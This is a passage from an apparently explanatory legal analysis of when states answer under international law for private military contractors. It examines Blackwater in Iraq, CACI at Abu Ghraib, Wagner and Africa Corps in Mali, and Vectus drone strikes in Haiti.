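| Runs a prisoner-of-war camp | Yes | The Geneva Conventions require a military officer to be in charge |
| Interrogates detainees | Very likely | The power to hold and question them comes from the state |
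| Guards a base against the enemy | Probably | The guards are taking part in the conflict |
| Guards an office far from the fighting | Doubtful | Private clients buy the same service |
| Cooks, builds or repairs vehicles | Usually not | Scholars disagree about work close to the front |

In 2011 several governments began to let merchant ships carry armed guards against Somali pirates. Maddocks argues that these guards exercise governmental authority, because no private person could carry weapons on board without the state's permission. This part of her argument may go too far, since by the same reasoning every holder of a gun licence might act for the state. The Commission's distinction between conferring public authority and merely regulating an activity also seems to count against it.

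Dickinson, in *Drones, Automated Weapons, and Private Military Contractors*, reports that a 24-hour combat patrol by an American Predator or Reaper drone could need up to 350 people, many of them contractors. Contractors have maintained and fuelled the aircraft, loaded weapons, helped with take-off and landing, and analysed the video. The US Air Force has said that they do not pilot drones while a mission is targeting someone or make targeting decisions. Dickinson thinks that analysis can shade into decision-making, and cites a 2013 press report of a contractor who watched live footage and in effect directed a Navy SEAL to a target. Refuelling a drone looks like a commercial service but telling a commando whom to go after does not, so whether a contractor exercised governmental authority has to be asked about each task.

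For these reasons, Article 5 probably covers hired strikes and detention where a lawful contract assigns the task, but much less of the support work around them. Lehnardt (2007), in *Private Military Companies and State Responsibility*, took a similarly moderate view of the law as a whole. She thought the fear that Western governments would use companies for "foreign policy by proxy" was only partly justified, because a state cannot evade responsibility merely by hiring a private actor.

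### When the company exceeds its orders

The difference between Articles 5 and 8 matters most when people exceed their authority or disobey instructions, because Article 7 covers empowered bodies but not people who come only under Article 8. Under Article 8, the state's responsibility for the guards who fired on a car near an aid convoy was open to argument. If the state's law had empowered them to use force on its behalf, the shooting would be attributable to the state even if it had ordered them to hold fire, as long as they were acting in their official capacity.

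Older case law gives some idea of where official capacity ends. Two Mexican officers shot a Frenchman named Caire after he refused their demand for money. In 1929 a claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their rank and used means it gave them. By analogy, a state is probably responsible if a contractor robs people at a checkpoint with a state-issued rifle and badge, but probably not if he robs a bar in another town on his day off.

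The same rule helps when a machine malfunctions. Suppose a state's law empowers a company to patrol a border with autonomous drones, and the contract forbids any attack outside a marked zone. After a faulty update, one drone attacks a village ten kilometres outside the zone. The company's staff released the drone as part of the patrol, so releasing it was the state's act, and the state cannot use the contract's limit to disown it. The relevant conduct is still that of the people who released, updated or failed to stop the drone.

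The state could still argue that the accident broke no rule, because the people involved had taken the precautions required by the law of armed conflict. It could also plead force majeure, the excuse for an irresistible force or unforeseen event that makes compliance materially impossible. Under Article 23, that plea fails if the state's own conduct helped cause the situation or if the state had assumed the risk. A government that let a company fly armed drones with a known error rate would have trouble on both points.

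### Contractors as part of the armed forces

Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare contains the same rule, and the International Court of Justice relied on both treaties when it held Uganda responsible for its soldiers' conduct in Congo. The International Law Commission cited Article 91 to show that soldiers' acts are still attributed to the state when they disobey orders. Some lawyers read "all acts" more broadly, so that a state also answers for crimes its soldiers commit for purely private reasons, which the Commission's own Article 7 would exclude.

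A contractor therefore has to be part of the armed forces, most clearly through formal enlistment or incorporation under national law. The Protocol's definition also covers all organised armed forces, groups and units that have an internal disciplinary system and are under a command that answers to the state for its subordinates' conduct. A company whose fighters take orders from an army headquarters could meet this definition without any change in its legal status. In 2009 guidance, the International Committee of the Red Cross accepted that a state can incorporate contractors in fact by giving them a continuous combat function.

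Most contractors are not members of the armed forces. The Third Geneva Convention recognises people who accompany the armed forces without being members, and lists supply contractors and civilian members of military aircraft crews among them. A company technician therefore does not become a soldier merely by working beside a drone crew.

A state that wants its contractors to have the privileges of soldiers has to accept responsibility for them as soldiers. Members of the armed forces may lawfully fight and, if captured, are entitled to be treated as prisoners of war. Civilians who fight can be prosecuted for it and are not entitled to that status, so a state that insists its contractors are civilians exposes them to trial. But Article 91 applies only in international armed conflicts and binds only parties to the Protocol, which the United States has signed but not ratified. In a civil war,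 a claimant would have to show that contractors incorporated into the armed forces were a state organ under Article 4.

### Organs on loan

Under Article 6, when one state lends an organ to another, the organ's acts count as the borrower's if it works for the borrower and under its direction, not on the lending state's instructions. Ordinary military cooperation is not enough. If an army lends a drone unit to a neighbouring state but keeps choosing the targets, the strikes remain the lending state's acts.

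Article 6 does not cover private companies, because the Commission excluded people and bodies that never had the status of an organ of the lending state. A government that pays a company to fight for an ally therefore cannot use Article 6 to pass responsibility on. Article 5 may have a similar effect, though. Suppose that one state pays the company and a second state authorises it by decree to use force on the second state's territory. Because the second state's law empowered the company, the company's strikes there are that state's acts under Article 5. The state that paid is responsible only if a claimant can show that it instructed or controlled the company, or committed some breach of its own.

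### Adoption after the event

On 4 November 1979 militants overran the United States embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. The attack lasted about three hours, and no Iranian police or soldiers tried to stop it. In *Diplomatic and Consular Staff* (1980), the International Court of Justice divided the events into the attack and what followed.

The Court did not attribute the attack itself to Iran. The militants held no official position, and there was not enough evidence that any state body had assigned them this specific operation. Three days before the attack, Ayatollah Khomeini, the country's leader, had urged students to "expand with all their might their attacks" on the United States and Israel. The Court thought it would go too far to treat such a general declaration as authority to seize an embassy. It also found that Khomeini's reported telephone call to congratulate the militants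 that evening did not change the independent character of the attack.

Iran had still broken its own duty to protect the embassy. The Court pointed out that Iranian authorities had been able to act when they chose to. In February 1979 Revolutionary Guards freed the American ambassador after an earlier attack, and in November officials promptly got militants out of an Iraqi consulate. Iran's failure on 4 November was due to more than negligence or a lack of means.

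The legal position changed as the occupation went on. On 5 November the foreign minister said that the government endorsed and supported the occupation. On 17 November Khomeini decreed that the hostages would stay where they were until the United States handed over the former Shah for trial and returned his property. Other Iranian authorities carried out this policy. The Court held that Iran, by approving the occupation and deciding to continue it, had made it an act of the state and the militants its agents. The Court ruled by twelve votes to three that Iran had to make reparation.

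Article 11 is based on this reasoning, and the Commission meant the article's requirement of adoption to exclude mere support or approval. In Tehran, praise on the first evening was not enough. The decisive facts were that Iran's leader used the hostages to put pressure on Washington and that the rest of the government went along.

The model is harder to apply to an air strike. Iran could adopt the detention of the hostages while it was still going on, but a strike is over in seconds, so a state can adopt it only afterwards. The Court never held that Khomeini's decree made Iran responsible for the original attack. The Commission went further in its commentary, suggesting that a clear and unqualified adoption should take effect retroactively. It relied on an arbitration between France and Greece, in which Greece had adopted a breach that Crete committed before it became Greek. Without retroactive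 effect, Article 11 would rarely apply to a single killing.

Suppose a company bombs a market. A minister who calls the pilots heroes has endorsed the strike, but that is probably not enough to make it the state's act. If the government announces that it destroyed a rebel base at the market as part of its own campaign, it comes much closer to adopting the strike. Renewing the company's contract falls between these cases. It may show only that the state tolerates what happened, unless officials renew the contract to continue the same attacks and say so.

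## What has happened when states fought through private military companies?

Criminal courts have tried private guards for murder, and civil courts have heard claims for damages against the companies that employed them. No international court has yet ruled on whether a private military company's violence was the act of the state that hired it. Statements about state responsibility in the two examples lawyers discuss most, American contractors in Iraq and Russian fighters in Mali, are therefore mostly inferences from public evidence.

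### Nisour Square

On 16 September 2007, guards from Blackwater, an American company that protected US diplomats in Iraq under a State Department contract, opened fire in Baghdad's Nisour Square. They killed 14 unarmed civilians and wounded at least 17, according to UN News (2020). Iraq could not try them because an order issued by the American-led occupation authority, still in force, gave foreign contractors immunity from Iraqi courts for acts done under their contracts.

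The US statute that extends federal criminal law to contractors abroad covered those working for the Defense Department, but it covered other agencies' contractors only if their work supported the Defense Department's mission. The guards argued that protecting diplomats did not. The D.C. Circuit rejected that argument in *United States v. Slatten* (2017). If the court had accepted it, the guards might have been beyond the reach of both countries' criminal courts.

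A jury convicted Nicholas Slatten, a former army sniper, of first-degree murder for firing the first fatal shots, and he received a life sentence. The jury found three other guards guilty of manslaughter, attempted manslaughter and a machine-gun offence, and they received 30 years each (JURIST, *Federal appeals court overturns Blackwater murder conviction*, 2017). The appeals court overturned Slatten's conviction and ordered new sentences for the others. Slatten's first retrial ended in a mistrial, but another jury convicted him and he again received life (U.S. Department of Justice, 2019). The other three received new sentences of 180, 168 and 151 months (U.S. Department of Justice, separate announcement, 2019). On 22 December 2020 President Trump pardoned all four.

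The defendants were individuals, so the judges did not have to ask whether the United States was responsible. A claimant would have had an arguable case that it was. The guards were on duty, carried weapons under a government contract and were protecting officials in a war zone, which would all count towards governmental authority under the criteria Maddocks proposes. If a court accepted that Article 5 applied, the guards' breach of the State Department's rules on the use of force would not matter. If it regarded them as ordinary bodyguards, the claimant would have to rely on Article 8, and the United States could answer that it had ordered an escort but had not ordered the shooting.

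The Blackwater pardons are easier to attribute to the United States, because a president is a state organ. Rudaw's *Blackwater pardons 'affront to justice': UN experts* quoted Jelena Aparac, who chaired the United Nations working group on mercenaries, as saying that the Geneva Conventions oblige states to hold war criminals accountable even when they are private contractors, and that the pardons violated American obligations. The working group's views do not bind states. The United States could also have argued that this obligation did not apply, because the Conventions' express duty to prosecute covers grave breaches in international conflicts, and by 2007 many lawyers regarded the war in Iraq as an internal one.

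Iraq banned Blackwater in 2009, but neither it nor any other state brought an international claim against the United States. Iraq could have gone to the International Court of Justice only with American consent or under a treaty that allowed the case, because the United States had withdrawn its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction during the Nicaragua case.

### Abu Ghraib

Interrogators employed by CACI, another American contractor, worked at Abu Ghraib prison near Baghdad in late 2003. They and members of the US military subjected detainees to sexual assault, forced nudity, dog attacks and prolonged stress positions, according to Just Security's *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case* (2026). Military courts convicted soldiers over the abuses, but prosecutors charged no CACI employee.

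The argument for attribution is much stronger for Abu Ghraib than for Nisour Square. The interrogators questioned an occupying army's prisoners, and only a state could give them that power. The Fourth Geneva Convention also makes the party that holds civilians in an international conflict or occupation responsible for how its agents treat them. But no state brought a claim over Abu Ghraib. The United States was immune from the detainees' claims in its own courts, so they sued the companies.

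Some of those suits failed early. In *Saleh v. Titan* (2009), the D.C. Circuit held that federal law blocked state tort claims against military contractors at the prison. *Al Shimari v. CACI*, which former detainees filed in Virginia in 2008, lasted longer because it also relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in US federal courts for certain violations of international law. Over 16 years, the courts reduced 20 claims to two, conspiracy to commit torture and conspiracy to commit cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment. In November 2024, a jury found CACI liable on both and awarded each of three men $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages.

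The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia, affirmed the verdict in March 2026. CACI had argued that as a military contractor it shared the government's immunity. The judges agreed that the United States was immune, but held that CACI could not share that immunity because it had never argued that the government authorised the specific acts. Evidence that officials ordered the abuse would help a contractor escape liability in an American court, but it would also help to prove under Article 8 that the abuse was an act of the United States. If nobody authorised the abuse, the company alone is liable, unless a claimant can rely on Article 5 or on the responsibility of the detaining power.

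The verdict was thrown out in 2026. In June the US Supreme Court decided *Cisco Systems v. Doe*, in which members of the Falun Gong movement accused an American technology company of helping China persecute them. The justices held that courts may not create new claims under the Alien Tort Statute, leaving only claims that correspond to three offences known in the eighteenth century: piracy, infringing the rights of ambassadors and violating safe conducts. On 28 August, in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* (2026), the Fourth Circuit vacated its own earlier ruling and ordered the trial court to dismiss the case without prejudice. It also dismissed as moot CACI's attempt to make the United States pay any judgment against the company.

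The three men had argued that their case fell within what the Supreme Court left open. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026), they compared CACI to pirates because it had pursued profit through cruelty, without a sovereign's authority, in a place no foreign sovereign controlled. Judge Quattlebaum replied in a concurring opinion that piracy means robbery on the high seas. On 30 November the men asked the Supreme Court to restore the verdict, as their lawyers announced in the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict* (2026), and the petition is pending. In the August ruling, the judges decided whether the men had a right to sue under this statute and did not clear CACI of wrongdoing.

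### The Montreux Document

While these cases went through the American courts, governments tried to agree on what the law already required. Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross led the talks, and in September 2008 seventeen states, including the United States, Iraq, Afghanistan, China and the United Kingdom, finalised the Montreux Document on private military and security companies in armed conflict. The first part restates existing law, and the second recommends about 70 good practices, such as vetting companies and checking their training before hiring them.

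The participating states agreed that hiring a company does not in itself make the contracting state responsible for what the company does. The state is responsible if the company's conduct is linked to it in one of the ways set out in Article 91 of Additional Protocol I or in Articles 5 and 8. Where those articles could be read in more than one way, the participating states mostly chose the stricter reading.

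The text defines control as actually exercising effective control over the company's conduct, which is the International Court of Justice's test rather than the looser one from Tadić. It defines empowerment as formal authorisation by law or regulation, which would make it harder to hold a government responsible for a company it used informally. It does not mention a state adopting a company's conduct afterwards, but the words "in particular" before the list show that it is not exhaustive.

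The Montreux Document is not a treaty, and the states that drafted it wrote that it neither limits nor enlarges their existing duties. Nearly 60 states now support it, along with the European Union, NATO and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, but Russia does not. A claimant can cite the document as evidence that many governments accept its legal rules as custom, but cannot sue a state for failing to follow one of its good practices.

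### Wagner in Mali

Mali's military government took power in coups in 2020 and 2021 and hired the Wagner Group, a Russian private military company, in late 2021 to help it fight Islamist armed groups. *A new court case might hold Mali responsible for the mercenaries* (Johari, 2026), a legal analysis, centers on a five-day operation in the town of Moura in March 2022. Investigators from the United Nations human rights office found reasonable grounds to believe that Malian troops and Wagner fighters had killed over 500 people there, most of them by summary execution. Mali denied the investigators access to the site.

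Malian soldiers took part, and their own conduct is attributable to Mali under Article 4. Attribution of Wagner's conduct matters most for killings by its own fighters, particularly in operations they led or conducted alone. *Who is Responsible?* (Freeman and Ghahremani, 2025) examined whether Russia or Mali was responsible for those killings.

Freeman and Ghahremani found it hard to attribute Wagner's conduct in Mali to Russia under any of the rules. Russian law did not make Wagner a state body, and the company had too much autonomy to count as a de facto state organ. Article 5 requires that Russian law empower the company, but Russian law makes private military companies illegal, so the ban helps Russia avoid responsibility. In June 2023, after Wagner's brief mutiny, President Putin said that Russia had paid it more than 86 billion roubles, about $1 billion, but Freeman and Ghahremani think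 this was mainly for the war in Ukraine. Under Article 8, the payments suggest influence, but there is no public evidence that Russian officials directed particular operations in Mali. Under Article 11, Russia has adopted some of Wagner's conduct in Ukraine but none of it in Mali.

The Tadić test might strengthen a claim against Russia, though a claimant would still have to show that Russia both paid for fighters and helped plan the campaign in Mali. Private security analysts told the Associated Press that Mali paid about $10 million a month to Russia, not to Wagner. If they are right, Wagner's deployment looks more like an arrangement between two governments, but that would not prove that Russia controlled what the fighters did.

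Freeman and Ghahremani see a closer link to Mali. They do not think Wagner was a Malian organ, even though some fighters reportedly wore Malian uniforms, because no Malian law integrated them and they sometimes operated without the army. Article 5 is more promising, because if Mali's contracts lawfully assigned military operations to Wagner, the company was exercising governmental authority, like the private prison guards in the Commission's example. But this conclusion depends on the terms of the contracts, which the government has never published.

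Under Article 8, whether Wagner's conduct is attributable to Mali varies from one operation to the next. Malian officers led some joint operations and Wagner led others. In Diallassagou in 2023, Wagner fighters were allegedly preparing to execute about 30 men against the instructions of Malian commanders, until the defence minister, Sadio Camara, stopped them. Freeman and Ghahremani cite this as the kind of control that supports attribution to Mali. It is evidence that a minister could stop a massacre when he chose to, but also that Wagner's fighters were willing to ignore Malian officers in the field. Under the International Court of Justice's approach, proving that Mali controlled this operation would not prove that it controlled the one in Moura or any other.

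Mali's government took credit for joint operations with Wagner, which is some evidence of adoption under Article 11, although praising an operation is not the same as adopting the killing of prisoners during it. In mid-2023 the foreign minister told the United Nations that the army conducted its operations "completely autonomously" and that no foreign force took part in the field. He was denying Wagner's role, but a claimant could use the statement to argue that the army was in command of the operations in which Wagner fighters killed civilians.

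Torture in Malian army camps may be easier to attribute to Mali than killings on patrol. In an article carried by allAfrica, *In Mali, From the Wagner Group to Africa Corps* (2026), Amnesty International reported that detainees suffered electric shocks, beatings and simulated drowning, including in camps at Léré and Nampala. Amnesty attributed the abuse mainly to Wagner members, but said the Malian armed forces fully knew of it. Holding prisoners is a clear exercise of governmental authority, and if soldiers allowed torture in their own camps, Mali would be responsible for that omission regardless of who employed the torturers.

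### How Africa Corps changes the answer

Wagner's leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, died in a plane crash in August 2023. The Russian government then set up Africa Corps, a new force under its defence ministry, overseen by military intelligence. Africa Corps deployed to Mali in late 2024 and took over when Wagner announced its departure in June 2025. By some estimates, 75 to 80 per cent of Africa Corps personnel are former Wagner members.

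The same fighters may therefore have worked for a nominally private company one month and for a government ministry the next. Freeman and Ghahremani think this change is a strong argument that Africa Corps is a Russian organ under Article 4, even though Russia calls it a company and has not formally made it part of the state. In the Commission's view, a state cannot avoid responsibility for a body that in truth acts as its organ by denying the body that status in domestic law. A claimant relying on Article 4 would not need to show who ordered a particular raid.

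Russia has since said more in public about its role in Mali. Human Rights Watch's *Mali* (2026), published in July, reports that in June 2026 the Russian foreign ministry acknowledged that Russian military personnel were working with Mali's armed forces, and the defence ministry said that its forces had used Su-24 aircraft against militants. On 15 June an aircraft that Malian military sources identified as an Su-24 bombed the village of Kyrnia, killing eight civilians, three of them children. Africa Corps claimed a successful strike on a "gathering place of terrorist groups" and posted a video, which researchers matched to the village. If Africa Corps is an organ of the Russian state, Russia's responsibility does not depend on that claim. If a court held that it is a separate company, the ministry statements would help to show that Russia had adopted the company's strikes as its own, although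 neither ministry appears to have mentioned Kyrnia by name.

Russia could still argue that it was aiming at a military target, since witnesses said at least 100 Islamist fighters were in Kyrnia that day. Human Rights Watch considered the strikes apparently indiscriminate, because most of the fighters were at a mosque about 150 metres from where the bombs fell and the bombs did not appear to be aimed at any specific military objective.

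The conclusions in the table come from Freeman and Ghahremani, updated for Russia's statements in 2026. No court has ruled on any of them.

| Route | Wagner and Russia | Wagner and Mali | Africa Corps and Russia | Africa Corps and Mali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State organ (Article 4) | Unlikely | Unlikely | Strong argument | Unlikely |
| Governmental authority (Article 5) | Doubtful, since Russian law bans such companies | Possible, if the contracts were lawful | Not needed if it is an organ | Possible, but too early to say |
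| Instructions, direction or control (Article 8) | No public evidence for Mali | Depends on the operation | Hard to show, but not needed if it is an organ | Depends on the operation |
| Adoption (Article 11) | Not for Mali | Some evidence from joint operations | Stronger since June 2026 | Little evidence |

### Two states responsible for one act

If an Africa Corps fighter shoots a villager, his act may be attributable to both Russia, because he belongs to a Russian organ, and Mali, because Malian law has empowered his unit to fight. Under Article 47, neither state can reduce its responsibility on the ground that the other is also responsible, and a claimant can proceed against either one alone. In 1992 the International Court of Justice let Nauru pursue Australia over damage from phosphate mining, although Australia had administered the island jointly with New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

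Russia could try to rely on Article 6, under which an organ lent to another state acts for the borrower alone. Freeman and Ghahremani think there would be a strong argument for holding only Mali responsible if the agreement placed Africa Corps under Mali's exclusive authority. The available evidence suggests that Mali did not have exclusive authority. On 10 July 2026, more than 100 Africa Corps fighters raided the village of Bombori and killed nine civilians, including four children. In a second report titled *Mali*, published in August, Human Rights Watch quoted a villager who said that "the Russians were in charge". Witnesses saw only four Malian soldiers, who mainly interpreted. If these accounts are accurate, Russia would find it difficult to show that it had handed over control.

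The same evidence makes it harder to use Article 8 against Mali, since supplying interpreters does not amount to directing a raid. Mali would still be responsible for its soldiers' own conduct, including any help they knowingly gave to the killers, and could be responsible for the whole raid under Article 5 if its law had empowered Africa Corps to carry it out. Human Rights Watch says Mali "cannot evade legal responsibility by leaving the atrocities to the Africa Corps".

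Shared responsibility could also arise in another way for the Wagner period. If Wagner's killings were Mali's acts and not Russia's, Russia might still be responsible under Article 16 for knowingly helping Mali commit them. Mali would then be responsible for the killings and Russia for its assistance.

### Proceedings over the abuses in Mali

Most of the victims are Malian, so the state that would normally bring a claim on their behalf is Mali, which invited the fighters in. Another state could act under Article 48, as The Gambia did against Myanmar, but none has sued Russia or Mali over these killings.

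Mali's own courts have done little. Amnesty International knew of no legal proceedings over abuses by government forces against civilians since 2023, and reported that victims were afraid to complain. Johari writes that after the United Nations published its findings on Moura in May 2023, the government opened an espionage prosecution against the people who produced them.

The International Criminal Court has had an investigation open in Mali since 2013, when the government of the time requested one, according to Arab News' *Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger announce exit from International Criminal Court*. The court tries individuals and cannot rule on state responsibility. Mali gave notice of withdrawal on 24 June 2026, and the withdrawal takes effect after a year, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). Under its statute, the court keeps jurisdiction over crimes committed while Mali was a member.

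On 20 April 2026 three organisations sued Mali before the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights over killings and other abuses in 2022, including at Moura and Hombori. One of them, TRIAL International, described the suit in *Landmark Case Filed Before African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights* (2026) as the first known case against a state for hosting and contracting private military actors. The organisations could file directly because Mali had accepted the court's power to hear cases from individuals and organisations, and did not withdraw that acceptance when it left other institutions. They cannot sue Russia there because Russia is not a party to the African Charter.

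The organisations want the court to hold Mali responsible both for the abuses and for failing to prevent, investigate and punish them. The judges could therefore find against Mali without deciding whether Wagner's killings were Mali's own acts. Johari expects a judgment on the merits to take years. In the court's case about the Ogiek people of Kenya, the merits judgment came five years after referral.

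## Who answers for the contractor drone strikes in Haiti?

Like Mali's military rulers, Haiti's government hired a foreign company to fight armed groups that its own forces could not defeat. In Haiti these are criminal gangs, several of which belong to a coalition called Viv Ansanm. Ackerson, in *Haiti's Vectus Gamble*, cites a United Nations estimate that by mid-2025 the gangs had overrun about 90 per cent of the capital, Port-au-Prince. The company is Vectus Global, an American firm led by Erik Prince, the founder of Blackwater. Since March 2025, its contractors and Haitian police have killed well over a thousand people with small explosive drones.

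### The task force and its contractors

On the afternoon of 1 March 2025, Prime Minister Alix Didier Fils-Aimé announced on X that he had created a task force to fight the gangs. At about the same time, explosive drones struck the base of Jimmy Chérizier, Viv Ansanm's leader, according to *Kamikaze Drone Operations* (2025), an investigation by the Haitian human rights group RNDDH. The task force combines certain police units with private contractors and operates outside the oversight of the Haitian National Police, according to an Associated Press report in The Republic. RNDDH complained of poor coordination between the two forces and objected to leaving the drones to "a team controlled by political authorities".

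The terms of the contract are mostly secret. International IDEA's *Private security deal sparks concern over oversight and sovereignty* (2025) reports that the government admitted in June 2025 that it was using foreign contractors, but did not clarify the terms or the payments. Ackerson describes a reported one-year security contract for joint operations, drones and training, and a reported ten-year deal under which Vectus would design and run a customs programme on the border with the Dominican Republic. Under the ten-year deal, Vectus would receive 20 per cent of any increase in customs revenue for three years and 15 per cent after that, plus a fee of 3 per cent on import volumes.

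Vectus planned to send nearly 200 people from various countries. According to JURIST's *Drone strikes put Haiti civilians at risk, rights group says*, the top American diplomat in Haiti confirmed that the contract covered quadcopter drones and "experienced fighters". Nearly 200 contractors were still at work when Il Post's *La campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang di Haiti* (2026) appeared on 2 December, so the government has presumably extended the one-year contract or replaced it.

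Accounts differ on who flies the drones. An unnamed source told Fox News that Prince would advise the government and its police. The New York Times, in a passage quoted by Small Wars Journal, reported in May 2025 that Prince's team had been operating the drones since March. The UN's *Quarterly Report on the Human Rights Situation in Haiti* (2026) says only that Vectus "supported" the drone operations. The police also handle the weapons; two officers died in August 2025 while handling a drone that had failed to explode. Most likely both contractors and police officers have flown the drones. In May 2026 Amnesty International's *Haiti* called on the authorities to clarify who operates them and under what legal framework.

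By all these accounts, a person flies each drone. Il Post describes a pilot in closed goggles who sees through the drone's camera until the drone explodes. Because a person picks the target, the Haiti strikes do not test how attribution works when a machine chooses. The legal difficulty is that a company may employ the pilot.

### Counting the strikes and the dead

Human Rights Watch published the most detailed count in March 2026. It analysed attacks reported by organisations operating in Haiti (Human Rights Watch map, 2026), interviewed doctors, victims' relatives and community leaders, and studied videos (Reuters, *Hundreds killed in Haiti drone strikes, including 60 civilians*, 2026). It concluded that drones had killed at least 1,243 people and injured 738 in 141 operations between 1 March 2025 and 21 January 2026. The dead included 43 adults and 17 children who reportedly did not belong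 to criminal groups.

CNN reported a far higher figure in October 2026, over 2,000 strikes since the task force began work, according to *Inside Erik Prince's secretive operation taking on Haiti's gangs* (Isenberg, 2026). CNN's count covers nine more months, but that cannot explain most of the difference. The unit of counting probably matters more, because Human Rights Watch counted operations, and one operation can involve several drones. RNDDH, for example, recorded five drones over the Grand-Ravine neighbourhood on 4 May 2025 and four on 20 May.

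Human Rights Watch recorded 57 operations between November 2025 and late January 2026, or about 20 a month. If that pace had held until mid-October, there would have been roughly 330 operations in total, and 2,000 strikes would mean about six drones per operation. That is slightly more than RNDDH's examples suggest, so Human Rights Watch may also have missed some attacks, which is likely in districts that gangs control.

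Il Post divided 1,243 deaths by about 140 strikes and got nearly nine deaths per drone, compared with about one in Ukraine. If most of those strikes used several drones, the number of deaths per drone was much lower.

The number of civilians among the dead is less certain than the total. Human Rights Watch and the UN human rights office each counted 60 people killed and 49 injured who had no link to gangs. They probably relied on much of the same information, so their matching counts are not strong confirmation. Relatives and gang members told Il Post that the drones had killed hundreds of civilians.

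The attack of 20 September 2025 shows how hard it is to establish even the basic facts. Gang leader Steevenson Albert was holding a birthday party in Simon Pelé, a poor neighbourhood of the capital, and had promised gifts to local children. According to RNDDH, a drone exploded at about 7:25 p.m. where the children were waiting, and a second hit the music area. Albert survived.

RNDDH counted 16 dead, eight of them children, and identified six girls aged three to twelve. Human Rights Watch counted nine children and one other person from outside the gang, according to Common Dreams. The UN's quarterly report lists four children killed and nine injured. Albert had many of the bodies taken to a morgue, which may have made an independent count harder.

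### Is Haiti responsible?

The prime minister and the police officers in the task force are organs of the state under Article 4. If an officer flew the drones over Simon Pelé, or the prime minister's office ordered the strike, the strike was Haiti's act whatever the status of Vectus. Vectus's status matters legally only if a contractor flew the drones and no claimant can show who gave the order.

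Vectus is unlikely to be a Haitian organ. It has an American owner, and Prince's security business also works in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Ecuador, so it does not depend completely on Haiti. The task force is a better candidate. The prime minister created it, police units serve in it, and it has no known existence apart from the government. If the task force is an organ, a contractor who flies drones as a member of it acts for the state just as a police officer in it does. Haiti could reply that the contractors only work alongside the task force, which is hard to check because the government refuses to publish the arrangements.

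Article 5 is probably the best basis for holding Haiti responsible for strikes that contractors carry out on their own. Using deadly force against suspected criminals is police work, which no private client could hire a company to do. Ackerson concludes that Haiti is directly responsible for Vectus personnel, although he conflates two rules by referring both to delegated authority and to the state's "direction and control".

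The weak point in applying Article 5 is its requirement that Haitian law empower the company, because outsiders cannot read the contract or test whether the transitional government had the power to sign it. It would be awkward for Haiti to argue that its own prime minister had hired the company illegally. If Article 5 does apply, Article 7 makes the company's conduct attributable to Haiti even if the company disobeyed an order to keep away from children.

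Under Article 8, the result depends on who chose the targets. The UN human rights office says many strikes appear to have been aimed at people identified in advance. If an official supplied the names, those strikes followed the state's instructions, and bystander deaths were arguably incidental to attacks the state had ordered. If the government only told Vectus to fight the gangs and the company chose whom to hit, the International Court of Justice's effective control test would be hard to meet. The looser Tadić test, if it applies to companies, would probably be met because Haiti pays for the campaign and takes part in it.

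The task force operates outside normal police oversight, but it is still tied to the state because it answers to the prime minister. To use this arrangement as a defence, Haiti would have to show that no official supervised the contractors, and so admit that it had let a company kill people without supervision.

The argument for adoption under Article 11 is weaker. According to RNDDH, the authorities first acknowledged the drones in a press release after the accident that killed the two officers in August 2025. They said nothing about the strikes of 6 and 20 September. Keeping the contractors on after those deaths is better evidence of adoption, but it is still ambiguous.

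### Were the strikes unlawful?

A court would probably attribute the strikes to Haiti on one legal ground or another, so the government's better defence is that the strikes broke no rule. The government has hardly made that argument in public. The prime minister's office, the defence minister, the police and Vectus did not immediately respond when Reuters asked them about Human Rights Watch's findings.

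Others have made parts of the case for the strikes. Although critical, RNDDH accepts that police often cannot reach gang strongholds and that drones can be effective if used properly. A clergyman told Il Post that drones had helped police capture a strategic post near Kenscoff, south of the capital, in an area where gangs killed 164 civilians in July and August. Prince has called his companies "gap-fillers" that provide law enforcement where governments lack the capacity. The unnamed source in Fox News' *Blackwater founder Erik Prince teams with Haitian government to fight gang violence* said the work had to be precise and reduce the risks to civilians.

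Colonel Justin Gorkowski, an American officer, told a congressional hearing in July 2026 that the operations had become "more and more discriminant". Later UN figures partly support his claim. Drones killed or injured 69 people outside the gangs in the first quarter of 2026, according to a UN statement quoted in Small Wars Journal's *Third Generation Gangs Strategic Note No. 61* (2026). They killed or injured nine in the second quarter, according to BINUH, the UN office in Haiti. But six of the nine were children, and casualties may also have fallen because there were fewer strikes. Il Post reports that the campaign has slowed recently because gangs have left some of the central districts that the drones hit most often.

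The UN human rights office says the company's involvement does not change Haiti's obligations. At a March 2026 briefing recorded in UNOG's *Haiti UN Human Rights report*, spokesperson Marta Hurtado said that states are accountable for private military companies they employ "to perform security functions on their behalf". The Montreux Document is more cautious, stating that hiring a company does not by itself make a state responsible. The two positions are close, however, because security work done on a state's behalf will often involve governmental authority, which can make the state responsible.

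Hurtado also said that some or even most of the strikes could be targeted killings. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, had told the Human Rights Council in October 2025 that most were "likely unlawful under international human rights law", as NY Carib News reported, but neither statement binds a court.

Their conclusion follows from the rules for policing. Under human rights law, officers may intentionally kill only when that is strictly unavoidable to protect life, and gang membership alone does not justify killing someone. According to Futurism, Human Rights Watch saw armed men in some of the videos but found no evidence that the people under attack posed an immediate threat to anyone's life. If this is right, the problem extends to many of the dead counted as gang members, as well as the 60 others.

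Haiti could argue that it is fighting an armed conflict. If the gangs were organised enough and the fighting intense enough, the law of armed conflict would allow it to attack gang fighters without waiting for an immediate threat. Ackerson writes that international law treats the crisis as internal criminal violence, while RNDDH invokes the humanitarian rules on distinction and precaution. Arguing that there is an armed conflict would also remove one of Ackerson's reasons for not classing the contractors as mercenaries, although Haiti has not joined the UN convention on mercenaries.

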